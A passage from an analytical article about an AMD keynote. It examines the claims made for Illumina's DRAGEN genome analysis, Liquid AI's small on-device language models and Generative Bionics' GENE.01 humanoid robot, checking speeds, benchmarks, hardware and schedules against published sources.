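DRAGEN solves a harder version of this problem, since differences can lie close together and involve missing or extra letters. The processor assembles the reads from each region that may contain differences into as many as 128 possible sequences. For each read and each sequence, the FPGA then adds up the probabilities of all the ways that sequence could have produced that read. Miller and colleagues call this the most computationally demanding step of the search for differences, and they spread it over more than 100 small engines on the FPGA. The processor combines the results to find the most probable pair of sequences.

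They tried the system on a sample from a patient whose diagnosis was known but withheld for the test. After they filtered for rare, potentially harmful differences, 16 remained in eight genes. Only two, both in the gene UNC13D, fitted the patient's symptoms and a pattern of inheritance. One appeared in 16 of 31 reads and came from the mother, and the other appeared in 18 of 35 and came from the father. With both copies of the gene damaged, the patient had a severe disease of the immune system.

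Getting from blood sample to provisional diagnosis took under 27 hours, compared with 50 for the team's earlier method. Much of the saving came from DRAGEN, which cut the analysis from about 15 hours to 40 minutes. The time saved is valuable for a newborn in intensive care, but sequencing still took about 18 hours, so faster chips would save little more time for a single patient.

### How fast is it?

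The NovaSeq X Plus reads over 100 genomes at a time, which makes speed more important. It contains two EPYC 7552 processors, with 96 cores between them, and four Alveo U250 FPGA cards, according to Illumina's *Inside DRAGEN and what enables efficient secondary analysis at scale* (2023). AMD acquired the Alveo line when it bought Xilinx. The smaller NextSeq 1000, NextSeq 2000 and MiSeq i100 also run DRAGEN on board, according to Illumina's *DRAGEN secondary analysis*. Laboratories can also run it on a separate server or in the cloud, where Amazon's AWS offers it on newer AMD FPGAs.

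The NovaSeq X Plus finishes a 30-fold genome about every four minutes, which requires placing 2.5 million reads a second. All 128 genomes would take about eight and a half hours. Other published times are longer, largely because the hardware and the tasks differ. In *Comprehensive and accurate genome analysis at scale using DRAGEN accelerated algorithms*, Behera, Catreux and colleagues (2024) needed about 30 minutes on a separate server, but they also searched for large rearrangements and repeated sequences. *Celeste*, a paper on a cloud system for large sequencing projects, reports an average of 1.4 hours per sample across 1,210 samples.

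| Source | Times each genome was read | DRAGEN's time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 40 | 41 minutes | 22.5 hours with other software on 608 Intel cores |
| Illumina | 30 | One genome every 4 minutes | About 6 times slower on a cloud machine with Nvidia A100 GPUs |
| *Celeste* | 30 | 1.4 hours | 78.9 hours with the project's earlier software |
| Behera and colleagues | 35 | About 30 minutes | – |

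All three comparisons involve different software as well as different chips, so they don't measure the benefit of the FPGA alone. Illumina also says that analysis on the NovaSeq X costs less than ten cents per genome, up to 170 times less than on A100 GPUs. But it spreads the cost of the sequencer's own hardware over five years and compares that with the on-demand price of renting GPUs in the cloud, so much of the difference may come from owning instead of renting.

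### Could Illumina manage without AMD?

Jacob Thaysen, Illumina's chief executive, said on stage that using AMD's chips is "the only way we can compute all that", according to Rev. An independent test suggests there are other ways. *Benchmarking accelerated next-generation sequencing analysis pipelines* (Samarakoon, Fournous and colleagues, 2025) reports analyses of ten genomes using DRAGEN on a server with Intel processors, Nvidia's Parabricks software on GPUs, and standard software on AMD EPYC processors alone.

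DRAGEN placed the reads 23 to 31 times faster than the EPYC processors alone and found differences 49 to 78 times faster. Eight Nvidia H100 GPUs placed reads about as fast as DRAGEN (20 to 30 times faster than the EPYC processors) and found differences faster than DRAGEN did (75 to 126 times faster than the EPYC processors). The GPUs had the shortest total time. When the researchers split each genome into parts and processed them together, the GPUs found differences up to 329 times faster than the EPYC processors.

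Eight H100s can draw 5.6 kilowatts, though, which is more than a sequencer has available. The NovaSeq X runs from a single 15-amp plug, which can supply at most 3.6 kilowatts at 240 volts, and the lasers, heaters and pumps need some of that. The GPUs' heat could also disturb the chemistry. FPGAs are therefore a sensible choice for this machine, and since Illumina has already designed its circuits for them, switching would be expensive. Illumina could replace the EPYC processors more easily, because DRAGEN has run on Intel processors for years.

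### How accurate are the results?

Behera and colleagues, most of them from Illumina and Baylor College of Medicine, tested DRAGEN on HG002, a DNA sample with a published, carefully checked list of differences. They compared DRAGEN with GATK, a widely used free program, and Google's DeepVariant. BWA and Giraffe are programs that place the reads.

| Software | False differences | Missed differences | Total errors |
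|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 2,735 | 8,722 | 11,457 |
| DeepVariant with Giraffe | 4,980 | 15,021 | 20,001 |
| DeepVariant with BWA | 3,695 | 24,090 | 27,785 |
| GATK with BWA | 38,622 | 29,163 | 67,785 |

The table covers single-letter changes and insertions or deletions of fewer than 50 letters. DRAGEN's accuracy on them was 99.85% by the F-measure, which is

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of real differences found, FP the false ones and FN the missed ones. The score fell to 98.64% on 273 medically important genes that are hard to read. It was only 82.6% for deletions of 50 letters or more and 76.9% for insertions of that size. DRAGEN did much better on these than the other programs in the test, but a 150-letter read often can't reach across a long change. HG002 is also a standard sample that developers use to improve their software, so results for an ordinary patient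 could be somewhat worse.

AMD's chips help with accuracy only indirectly. Illumina argues that the FPGA's speed lets it use more demanding calculations without making customers wait. The improvements Behera and colleagues describe are in DRAGEN's methods. For example, DRAGEN now compares reads with sequences from 32 other people as well as the standard genome, which helps it place reads that contain common genetic differences.

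### More data than YouTube?

Thaysen also said that Illumina's sequencers generate more data every day than YouTube. Proffitt (2025), in *Illumina at JPM*, quotes him as saying a year earlier that they produced over 480 petabases, or 480 million billion letters, in 2024. He equated this to about 5 million genomes, which fits the estimate of 90 billion letters each. The 2024 total averages about 1.3 petabases a day. Illumina's *ILMN Q4 & Fiscal Year 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) reports that output from its connected larger machines grew by more than 30% in the year to late 2025. If output from all its machines grew at the same rate, they were producing about 1.7 petabases a day by the time of the keynote.

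Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) reports that 500 hours of video are uploaded to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day, with 35% in 4K. The 500-hour figure is getting old, since YouTube last stated it in February 2023, according to Elite Content Marketer. YouTube now reports over 20 million uploads a day. The two figures imply an average video length of about two minutes, which is plausible with so many short clips.

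The comparison between the two companies depends on how many bytes one assumes for a letter or an hour of video, so the table gives a low and a high estimate for each. The video speeds are assumptions because YouTube doesn't publish an average.

| Estimate | Illumina, per day | YouTube uploads, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 petabytes (letters only, two bits each) | 1.6 petabytes (all video at 5 megabits a second) |
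| High | 3.4 petabytes (letters and quality scores as plain text) | 6.2 petabytes (4K video at 40 megabits a second, the rest at 8) |

Thaysen's claim holds if Illumina's data is in its bulkiest form and the videos are small. In a fairer comparison, with both in a compact form, YouTube is probably ahead. Counting the photographs that the sequencers take would greatly raise Illumina's total, but counting videos before compression would also greatly raise YouTube's. The claim is reasonable if it means that the two amounts are similar.

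### The AI that Thaysen was looking forward to

DRAGEN includes some machine learning, which checks the list of differences and removes likely mistakes. Thaysen was more excited about using generative AI to combine data on genes and proteins, which he expected to change how scientists understand biology. DRAGEN can find an unusual letter in a patient's gene, but scientists often don't know what that letter does. A model of the cell might eventually predict its effect.

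Illumina has made progress on this since the keynote. That same month, it introduced the Billion Cell Atlas, with AstraZeneca, Merck and Eli Lilly as its first partners. Scientists build the atlas by altering genes in individual cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and measuring how each cell responds, which produces training data for AI models. In October, Illumina (2026) launched the BioInsight Platform, which brings together software for analysing genetic and other biological data. In November, Illumina (2026) announced that its AI laboratory had used the atlas to win the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California.

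Thaysen said at the keynote that he looked forward to what AMD and Illumina would do together, but the companies don't appear to have announced any joint AI work since. In January 2025, Illumina announced a partnership with Nvidia on AI models of biology.

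## What can Liquid AI's small models do on a PC?

Liquid AI's small models can summarise text, call other programs, transcribe speech and describe pictures on an ordinary laptop, and they produce text faster than people can read. They contain much less knowledge than the large models in data centres. Ramin Hasani said on stage that the newest one followed instructions better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test results Liquid published with it compare it only with models of about its size.

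### Why run a model on a laptop?

Hasani's three reasons were privacy, speed and continuity, by which he meant that the software keeps working without an internet connection. Privacy is probably the strongest reason, because a hospital or law firm may have files that it can't legally send to another company's servers, and a model on the laptop can process them without sending them anywhere.

The time saved by running a model on the PC depends on the task. A request to a data centre might spend 150 milliseconds on the network and in a queue. That delay is unnoticeable in one long answer, which a data-centre GPU will often finish sooner than a laptop would. But for a program that makes 20 short requests in a row, the delays add up to three seconds.

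Running a model locally is also very cheap once someone has bought the laptop. If its processor draws 30 watts and generates 116 tokens a second, the speed Liquid measured on one of AMD's chips, it would produce about 418,000 tokens in an hour for less than a cent of electricity. Software companies benefit most, because their costs no longer rise with every request.

### Memory sets the limits

A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up

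M = N × b / 8

bytes. For 1.2 billion parameters, that comes to 2.4 gigabytes at 16 bits, 1.2 at 8 bits and 0.6 at 4 bits. Developers usually train at 16 bits and round the numbers afterwards, which costs some accuracy. Since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a common format called Q4_0 gives each group of 32 parameters a shared 16-bit scale. This raises the average to 4.5 bits, or nearly 0.7 gigabytes for the whole model.

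A trillion-parameter model would need 500 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, while many laptops have 16 or 32 gigabytes for everything they run. Su said that AMD's Ryzen AI Max, a PC processor with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, could run a 200-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per parameter, that model would need 100 gigabytes.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text on a PC, as it does for chatbots in a data centre. The Ryzen AI 9 HX 370, the AMD laptop chip in most of Liquid's tests, can read at most about 128 gigabytes a second. It has to read all 0.66 gigabytes of the model for each token, so it can generate at most about 190 tokens a second. At 16 bits per parameter, the limit would be about 53. AMD's MI355X data-centre chip reads its memory more than 60 times as fast.

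One way around this limit is to use only part of the model for each token. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) introduces a model with 24 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active at a time. At 4 bits, the model takes up about 12 gigabytes of memory but reads only about one gigabyte per token. It generates 184 tokens a second on Apple's M5 Max.

Power matters most for software that runs all day. At 30 watts, a processor would empty a 60-watt-hour battery in two hours.

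### Most layers look back only two tokens

The LFM2.5 models that Hasani announced use the same basic architecture as Liquid's previous generation, LFM2. In many language models, every layer uses attention, so the KV cache grows quickly as the text gets longer, and reading the cache takes more time.

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 16 layers, only six of which use attention. The other ten use a gated short convolution, which mixes each token with just the two before it. From its input for token t, the layer calculates three lists of numbers, B_t, C_t and h_t. Then

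y_t = B_t · h_t

z_t = w₀y_t + w₁y_(t−1) + w₂y_(t−2)

output_t = W(C_t · z_t)

Each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ (a separate set for each entry) and the matrix W are learned in training. B and C act as gates. Where B is near zero, it keeps that part of the token out of the mix, and where C is near zero, it keeps that part of the mix out of the layer's output.

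Ten of these layers can carry information across at most 20 tokens. The six attention layers have to make longer connections, such as between "she" on page three and a name on page one.

The model saves memory by using attention in only six of its 16 layers. The rest are convolution layers, which each store data for only two earlier tokens. Each attention layer stores 1,024 numbers per token, so the six together need about 12 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up 0.4 gigabytes. If all 16 layers used attention, it would take up almost 1.1 gigabytes, more than the 4-bit model itself.

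Liquid arrived at this design by testing many candidates on two devices, a Samsung phone and the HX 370. It rejected designs that were too slow or used too much memory, then compared the rest on more than 50 quality tests. Several more elaborate layer types that are popular in other efficient models brought no overall improvement. An AMD chip therefore had some influence on the design, though the search used only the chip's CPU.

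In measurements on the HX 370, LFM2-1.2B's writing speed fell by 11% when the text before the reply grew from about 1,000 tokens to 4,000, compared with 24% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 37% for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has a different design, slowed by only 4% and was faster than LFM2 at both lengths.

### The five versions

Hasani announced five LFM2.5 models, all free to download. He called one a chat model, but Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* lists a base model in its place.

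| Model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Base | A starting point for developers who want to train their own version |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | General use, including chat |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-JP | Japanese |
| LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | Questions about images |
| LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B | Speech and text, as both input and output |

The Japanese model shows why Liquid offers separate versions. It scores 58.1 on a test of following instructions in Japanese, compared with 41.8 for the general model of the same size. Liquid later released a sixth version, which reasons before it answers. According to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, it runs in less than 900 megabytes of memory.

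Liquid trained the base model on 28 trillion tokens, up from 10 trillion for LFM2. That is over 23,000 tokens per parameter, far more than a developer would use to get the best model for a given training budget. But Liquid pays for training once, and every user gets a better model that still fits on a laptop.

### Does it follow instructions better than Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Hasani said the 1.2-billion-parameter model was better at following instructions than DeepSeek's models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores Liquid AI published at launch compare the Instruct model with five others of between 1 and 2 billion parameters, but not with DeepSeek's models or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

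| Test | What it measures | LFM2.5-1.2B | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Simple instructions | 86.2 | 80.1 (Granite 4.0 H 1B) |
| IFBench | Less familiar instructions | 47.3 | 24.9 (Granite 4.0 H 1B) |
| Multi-IF | Instructions over several turns, in several languages | 61.0 | 56.5 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| BFCLv3 | Calling other programs | 49.1 | 52.4 (Granite 4.0 1B) |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 44.4 | 42.9 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
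| GPQA | Advanced science | 38.9 | 34.9 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 14.0 | 9.3 (Qwen3-1.7B) |

These are very good results for such a small model, especially on IFBench, where it scores almost twice as high as its nearest rival. Liquid also claims the best tool-use results in this class, but two of IBM's Granite models score higher on BFCLv3.

Hasani may have had a real comparison in mind. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or leaving out commas, but not whether what it writes is true. A small model with the right training can come close to a much larger one on a test like this, because the task needs little knowledge and scores can't go above 100. The phrase "DeepSeek's models" could also include some with only 1.5 billion parameters.

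Scores from different companies aren't always comparable, though. Small models often lose marks by giving the right answer in the wrong format, so Liquid wrote its own scoring software for LFM2 that accounts for the answer formats LFM2 and several small rivals tend to use. A fair test would run LFM2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the same software. Even if LFM2.5 won, that wouldn't support Hasani's broader promise of "frontier model quality right on a device".

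The other scores show how far the model was from that. GPQA offers four choices per question, so its score of 38.9% is only modestly better than the 25% expected from guessing. On AIME25, the model got about six out of seven problems wrong.

Small reasoning models have another weakness, which Liquid calls a "doom loop". The model repeats a phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until its context is full. At 116 tokens a second, filling a 32,768-token context this way would take almost five minutes. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) says small reasoning models are more prone to these loops and presents a training method that makes them up to 90% less frequent.

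### How fast is it on AMD's PC chips?

Hasani said Liquid had optimised the models for the CPU, GPU and NPU in AMD's Ryzen AI processors, but the launch figures include AMD speeds only for the CPU. The table adds two later models and one Qualcomm NPU for comparison. All speeds are in tokens per second.

| Chip | Part used | Model | Reading | Writing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | CPU | LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 2,975 | 116 | 856 MB |
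| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | CPU | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,008 | 62 | 1,465 MB |
| AMD, model not named | CPU | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | – | 239 | Under 1 GB |
| AMD Ryzen, model not named | CPU | LFM2.5-2.6B | – | 113 | Under 2.5 GB |
| Snapdragon X Elite | NPU | LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 2,591 | 63 | 0.9 GB |

A model processes a prompt much faster than it generates text because the processor can apply each parameter to many prompt tokens at once. A one-hour meeting contains around 12,000 tokens of speech. The HX 370 could probably process the transcript and generate a short summary in about ten seconds.

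Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports 239 tokens a second, and its *LFM2.5-2.6B* reports 113 for the larger model. Both figures almost certainly come from a chip other than the HX 370. At 4 bits per parameter, each speed would require reading about 160 gigabytes a second, more than the HX 370 can manage. The Ryzen AI Max has memory twice as fast, which would be enough. An ordinary Ryzen laptop will probably run at a speed closer to the first row.

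The GPU in a Ryzen AI processor would mostly speed up processing the prompt. Its maximum speed for generating text is about the same as the CPU's because the two share memory.

AMD's NPU is harder to judge because Liquid's launch table gives NPU speeds only for Qualcomm chips. Liquid named AMD as a launch partner for running the models on NPUs, and later added FastFlowLM, whose software runs language models on AMD's NPUs. Qualcomm's Snapdragon NPU generated text about half as fast as AMD's CPU, which suggests that the reason to use an NPU is to save power and leave the CPU free for other programs. The table doesn't list power use, which would be more useful than speed for judging an assistant that runs all day on a battery.

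### LFM3 arrives in October

Hasani's second announcement was LFM3, a model due later in 2026. He promised it would take text, images and sound together, reply in text or speech in ten languages, and respond to audiovisual input in under 100 milliseconds.

Liquid AI released LFM3 on 27 October. *Introducing LFM3* (Liquid AI, 2026) describes six models of around 2 billion parameters, all developed from the same base: one each for text, vision and audio, an "omni" model that combines the three, and two for making decisions. The text model has 24 layers. Thirteen are convolutions, which now cover seven tokens instead of three, and six use full attention. The other five use attention over only the last 256 tokens, an approach Gemma 3 also uses in most of its layers. In its search for a design, Liquid tested candidates on 14 combinations of device and software, including AMD's Ryzen AI.

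It is less clear whether LFM3 met the 100-millisecond target. The Product Hunt listing on hunted.space says the audio model can begin its reply in as little as 50 milliseconds and handles 18 languages, but it doesn't name the device. Speech was also the easier part of the promise, since a headline on Liquid AI's news page credited LFM2-Audio with a response time under 100 milliseconds in October 2025, three months before the keynote. Hasani added video, so the target applies to the omni model, and the listing gives no response time for that model.

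The 100-millisecond target would be hard for a laptop's CPU to meet. Liquid says LFM3's text model runs about as fast as LFM2 for its size on short prompts, which is roughly 2,000 tokens a second on the HX 370. At that speed it could read 200 tokens in 100 milliseconds. A single picture can easily take up more tokens than that, and turning the picture into tokens takes additional time. *Core Upgrades Enable Structured Outputs on Edge*, a second-hand summary, gives 944 milliseconds for one of Liquid's small vision models to process an image on a Ryzen AI Max+ 395. That probably includes the whole answer, so the first word would come sooner. A GPU could also reduce the time.

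The text model has improved a great deal since January. The table compares it with an older Liquid model and a much larger one from Alibaba.

| Test | LFM3-1.7B | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less familiar instructions (IFBench) | 73.0 | 60.5 | 48.8 |
| Office tasks in business software (AutomationBench) | 41.3 | 0.9 | 15.1 |
| Fixing bugs in real programs (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.4 | 18.0 | 51.2 |
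| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 63.4 | 57.8 | 80.4 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 7.2 | 5.9 | 16.4 |

Training can teach a small model to carry out a task, but a model with fewer parameters can't hold as many facts. The improvement on AutomationBench is so large that Liquid probably trained LFM3 on very similar tasks, and it may do less well in an office whose software works differently.

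LFM3 does seem better than Qwen3.5-9B at declining questions it can't answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, it answered 7% of the questions correctly, against 13% for Qwen. But Liquid's figures imply that LFM3 answered about 7% wrongly and declined the rest, whereas Qwen answered about 41% wrongly. On a laptop with an internet connection, a model that declines can search for the answer instead.

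### The agent that goes to meetings

Hasani demonstrated what he called a proactive agent, which starts work without waiting for a request. A sales manager is busy with a spreadsheet when a meeting is due. The agent offers to attend in the manager's place, joins the call, transcribes it and writes a summary. It can also draft replies to emails. Su asked whether people could trust it, and Hasani replied that everything would run offline, under the user's control.

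He then said Liquid was working with Zoom to bring these features to Zoom's platform, but gave no date. It's unclear how far that plan has got. In its LFM3 announcement, Liquid AI covers other parts of the demonstration. The company says LFM3 can sort an inbox, manage a calendar and send a morning briefing, using agent programs such as OpenClaw, but doesn't mention attending meetings.

Running the model on the laptop would also protect privacy less than Hasani implied. The agent's notes could stay there, but the call still passes through Zoom's servers, and the other people in the meeting might object to a recording no matter where the agent stores it.

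Transcription is a weak point too. Liquid AI's *LFM2-Audio* reports tests of an earlier speech model on several collections of recordings. The model got 2% of the words wrong in clearly read audiobooks, but 15.6% in AMI, a set of recorded meetings where people interrupt each other and sit far from the microphone. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, a widely used transcription model, did slightly worse on the meetings, at 16.7%. Many such errors are harmless, but some matter, such as a wrong price or date in a sales call.

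Liquid's own tests partly answer Su's question. On Claw-Eval, a set of general tasks for agents, LFM3-1.7B scored 68.6 on average but completed only 51.4% of the tasks on all three attempts. Qwen3.5-9B, with over five times as many parameters, was about as consistent, at 51.9%. An agent with that record can save time by drafting emails, but the sales manager would still need to read them before sending them.

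## What do AMD chips do in Generative Bionics' humanoid robot?

AMD's chips are meant to read the sensors in the robot's skin, coordinate its movements and run its AI models without a data centre. The robot, GENE.01, was only a design when Daniele Pucci unveiled it at CES. Generative Bionics had a working prototype by July 2026. It now expects pre-series production and the commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, well after the date Pucci gave on stage.

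### iCub and its descendants

Generative Bionics is a spin-out of the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa, and AMD is an investor. Pucci said the work began with the idea that a machine may need a humanlike body to understand the human world. IIT built iCub, a robot the size of a small child, to study how people learn and think. A larger version, iCub3, was the basis for ergoCub, which helps people lift things, and for the latest iRonCub, which flies.

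*iRonCub 3* (Gorbani, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports the first liftoff of a jet-powered humanoid robot. The robot had two turbines on its arms and two in a jetpack, and was tethered to a crane in case the controller failed. It stayed in the air for about three seconds, touched down briefly, and took off again for another three. It drifted about 60 centimetres sideways before the controller shut it down because its orientation was too far off. *Tutti i record di GENE.01* (Lopes, 2026) quotes Pucci as saying that the company has not considered flight as a use for GENE.01 "for now".

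ErgoCub is more relevant to factory work. In *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots*, Sartore, Elobaid and colleagues (2026) simulated a person and a robot lifting a load together and used the results to choose the length of ergoCub's limbs. They then asked a volunteer to raise and lower a light load, alone and with the robot. The robot's help reduced the peak torque, or turning force, at the base of the volunteer's spine by 43% with an empty load, 49% with one kilogram and 29% with two.

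The reductions are large, but only one volunteer did the lifting. When the volunteer lifted alone, their back was under more strain with one kilogram than with two, so posture probably affected the results at least as much as weight did. The volunteer wore motion sensors and force-sensing shoes, which ergoCub needed to estimate the strain. A factory would have to equip its workers similarly to get the same information.

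### What the skin can feel

GENE.01 has sensors across its body that detect touch, force, temperature and nearby objects, according to the July announcement of the working robot (Generative Bionics, 2026). These sensors can pick up things a camera can't, such as a hand pressing on the robot's back or how firmly the robot is holding a pipe.

The company's announcements don't explain how each sensor works. iCub's skin uses capacitors, which store electric charge on two conducting layers with a soft material between them. The capacitance is

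C = εA/d

where A is the area of the layers, d is the distance between them, and ε depends on the material. If a finger squeezes the soft layer to 90% of its thickness, the capacitance rises by about 11%. A circuit measures the change and converts it to pressure. Some capacitive sensors can also detect a hand before it touches them, because the hand disturbs their electric field.

Such early warning could prevent an injury. If a robot's arm is moving at half a metre a second and its skin detects a person five centimetres away, the robot has a tenth of a second to stop.

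Touch is also useful for training. A person can guide the robot through a task while its sensors record the force as well as the movement. Generative Bionics points out that a robot can't learn from video how tightly to grip an object.

Pucci said the company uses the same touch sensors in a shoe for patients recovering their ability to move. The shoe can send its readings to the robot, which could work out whether a patient needs help and on which side. For example, someone who keeps 80% of their weight on the left foot may need support on the right.

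### From a touch to a movement

Suppose a worker pushes GENE.01's hand away while it is holding a part. A typical control loop would respond like this:

1. Sensors in the skin measure the pressure at many points. Nearby electronics turn the measurements into numbers and record when each one arrived.
2. The computer combines them with the angles of the robot's joints to work out where the push is, how strong it is and which way it points.
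3. It decides how far to give way. One common rule is v = v₀ + F/D, where v₀ is the hand's planned velocity, F is the force of the push and D sets how stiff the robot feels. If D is 200 newton-seconds per metre, a push of 20 newtons changes the hand's velocity by 0.1 metres a second.
4. It calculates speeds for all the joints that will move the hand this way and keep the robot balanced.
5. Small circuits in the joints adjust the current to the motors. The sensors take new readings, and the loop starts again.

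The parts of this process run at different speeds. In ergoCub, the software that plans and adjusts its steps runs 50 times a second, and the program that calculates joint speeds runs 500 times a second. The joint controllers in iRonCub run 1,000 times a second. Generative Bionics' announcements don't give these figures for GENE.01.

### Why not use a data centre?

A loop that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond per cycle. A message to a data centre and back typically takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, so the robot would miss 20 to 50 cycles while it waited. Even on a perfect network, the data centre would have to be less than 100 kilometres away to leave any time for calculation, because light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond.

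The delay matters most when the robot touches something. Suppose its hand hits a worker's arm at half a metre a second, and the robot's padding and the worker's flesh together push back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of compression. The force rises by 5 newtons every millisecond until the robot reacts. It is barely noticeable after one millisecond but reaches 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kilograms, after 30.

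Pucci said that touch, balance and safety loops "cannot wait for the cloud". For balance, the case is a little weaker. He described walking as falling forward, and engineers often model a walking robot as an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height h and a horizontal distance x from the point that supports it, it accelerates away from that point at

a = gx/h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With its centre of mass one metre up, a motionless robot that is leaning by 2 centimetres will be leaning by 2.1 centimetres after a tenth of a second, 5 after half a second and 23 after a full second. It could therefore survive a delay of 50 milliseconds in deciding where to put its foot. But if the network failed for a second, the robot would probably fall over.

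The same problem makes an emergency stop difficult. An ordinary factory robot stays where it is when someone cuts the power, but a humanoid needs its motors and computers to stay upright. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that GENE.01 has independent control systems for safety and that the industry is still developing international safety standards for humanoids.

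### Which chip does what?

Pucci named two AMD product lines for the robot itself, Ryzen AI Embedded and Versal AI Edge, and said AMD's CPUs and GPUs would handle simulation and training. AMD's *Fast, Efficient Processing, From Real-Time Control to AI Reasoning* describes how the company divides the work in robots generally. The table combines the two accounts, so GENE.01's exact arrangement may differ from what it shows.

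| AMD chips | Location | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI Embedded | On the robot | Recognising objects and people, planning, coordinating movements |
| Versal AI Edge | On the robot | Combining data from the skin and cameras, fast control, safety |
| CPUs and GPUs | Off the robot | Simulating the robot and training its AI models |

Versal's advantage over an ordinary processor is that its rewirable circuits can read many of the skin's sensors at once and take the same time on every cycle. A program on an ordinary processor sometimes has to wait while the processor does something else. An ordinary processor could still handle the amount of data. If the robot had 4,000 sensors and read each one 1,000 times a second, at two bytes per reading, they would produce 8 megabytes a second.

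The slower AI models can run on the Ryzen chip. HotHardware reports AMD's timings for the X100 series, the more powerful of two new Ryzen AI Embedded lines. Its CPU can run a control loop in as little as 125 microseconds, and its NPU can classify an image in less than 0.4 milliseconds. AI reasoning on its GPU takes up to 92 milliseconds, enough time for a loop running 1,000 times a second to complete 92 cycles. So a reasoning model can decide to pick up a pipe, but faster software has to control the grip.

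The 125-microsecond figure is a best case, but safety depends on the slowest cycle. Pucci made a similar point in his December interview with Robotics & Automation News, when he distinguished a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case".

It's unclear which Ryzen chip the prototype contains. AMD announced the P100 and X100 series on the day of the keynote (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but neither was in production. NXTmag's *AMD Expands Ryzen AI Embedded Portfolio* says production of the smallest P100 models starts in the second quarter of 2026. AMD began sending X100 samples to customers in June and expected production in the fourth quarter (AMD, 2026). If the robot that appeared in July had an X100, the chip was one of those samples.

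GENE.01's joints may not use AMD chips. AMD sells chips for controlling motors, but Generative Bionics is developing the robot's actuators, which move the joints, with the German company Synapticon.

### Does the robot need AMD?

Other chips can do much of this work. ErgoCub balances, walks and carries up to six kilograms with an Intel Core i7 processor as its main computer. It kept walking when someone pushed its arm with a force of roughly 60 to 100 newtons. GENE.01 has to process more data from its skin and probably run larger AI models, but Intel and Nvidia also sell chips for robots.

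Pucci's main argument for AMD was convenience. He praised the idea of "one computer architecture from one partner end to end", which should make it easier to get help when parts don't work together. But "one architecture" is an exaggeration, because Ryzen chips run ordinary PC programs, Versal chips need engineers to design circuits, and AMD's data-centre GPUs use ROCm.

In July, AMD (2026) launched its Robotics Partner Network to help robotics products work together better. The network includes makers of robot hardware, sensors, software and simulators whose products AMD has checked on its chips. Members pay no fees and can start from a ready-made AMD computer and software for ROS 2, a widely used system for connecting a robot's programs.

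The launch announcement doesn't name Generative Bionics, but Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC* lists it among AMD's robotics collaborators. The network could save the company some work on cameras and simulation, but it's less likely to help with the skin, the most unusual part of GENE.01. The company's competitors can also join the network.

AMD's data-centre chips could become more important as Generative Bionics trains its robots. Pulcini (2026), in *Generative Bionics*, reports plans for three "Physical AI Data Factories", which will combine physical robots, simulation and computing to produce training data. The first, a 5,000-square-metre site in Italy, is due in 2027.

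### From a design to a prototype

Like AMD's recap, Generative Bionics' press release from the day of the keynote calls GENE.01 a "concept". The release, reproduced in Analytics Insight's *Generative Bionics Unveils GENE.01 During AMD Opening Keynote at CES 2026* (2026), schedules the robot's launch for the fourth quarter of 2026. On stage, Pucci promised that the company would manufacture its first commercial humanoid in the second half of the year.

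Generative Bionics made quick progress at first, announcing a fully functional GENE.01 on 20 July, about six months after the keynote. It also published a free computer model of the robot that developers can use to test software in simulation before they have access to a real one.

The company's later schedule shows that GENE.01 is not "market-ready", the term used in the July announcement. If pre-series production starts in 2028 at the earliest, the first commercial robot will be at least one year, and possibly four years, later than Pucci promised. The company did keep its promise of a launch if that only meant a working robot, because the prototype arrived before the fourth quarter.

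The delay could be a disadvantage because other companies are already selling humanoids. Counterpoint Research projects that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 of them in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News.

### Who is the steel maker?

Pucci also said the company was working with "a leading steel manufacturer" to use its robots in dangerous workplaces. Neither he nor the company's January and July announcements named the manufacturer. One plausible candidate is Duferco, a steel and energy group that Il Sole 24 Ore's *Generative bionics* (2026) lists among the investors. There is no public sign that a steelworks has started using GENE.01.

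The first named customer was the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri, which wants a humanoid that can weld. Generative Bionics plans to replace the robot's hands with welding tools, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. This version would have little need for a sensitive grip, but the skin on the rest of its body could still help it avoid hurting people in cramped parts of a ship.

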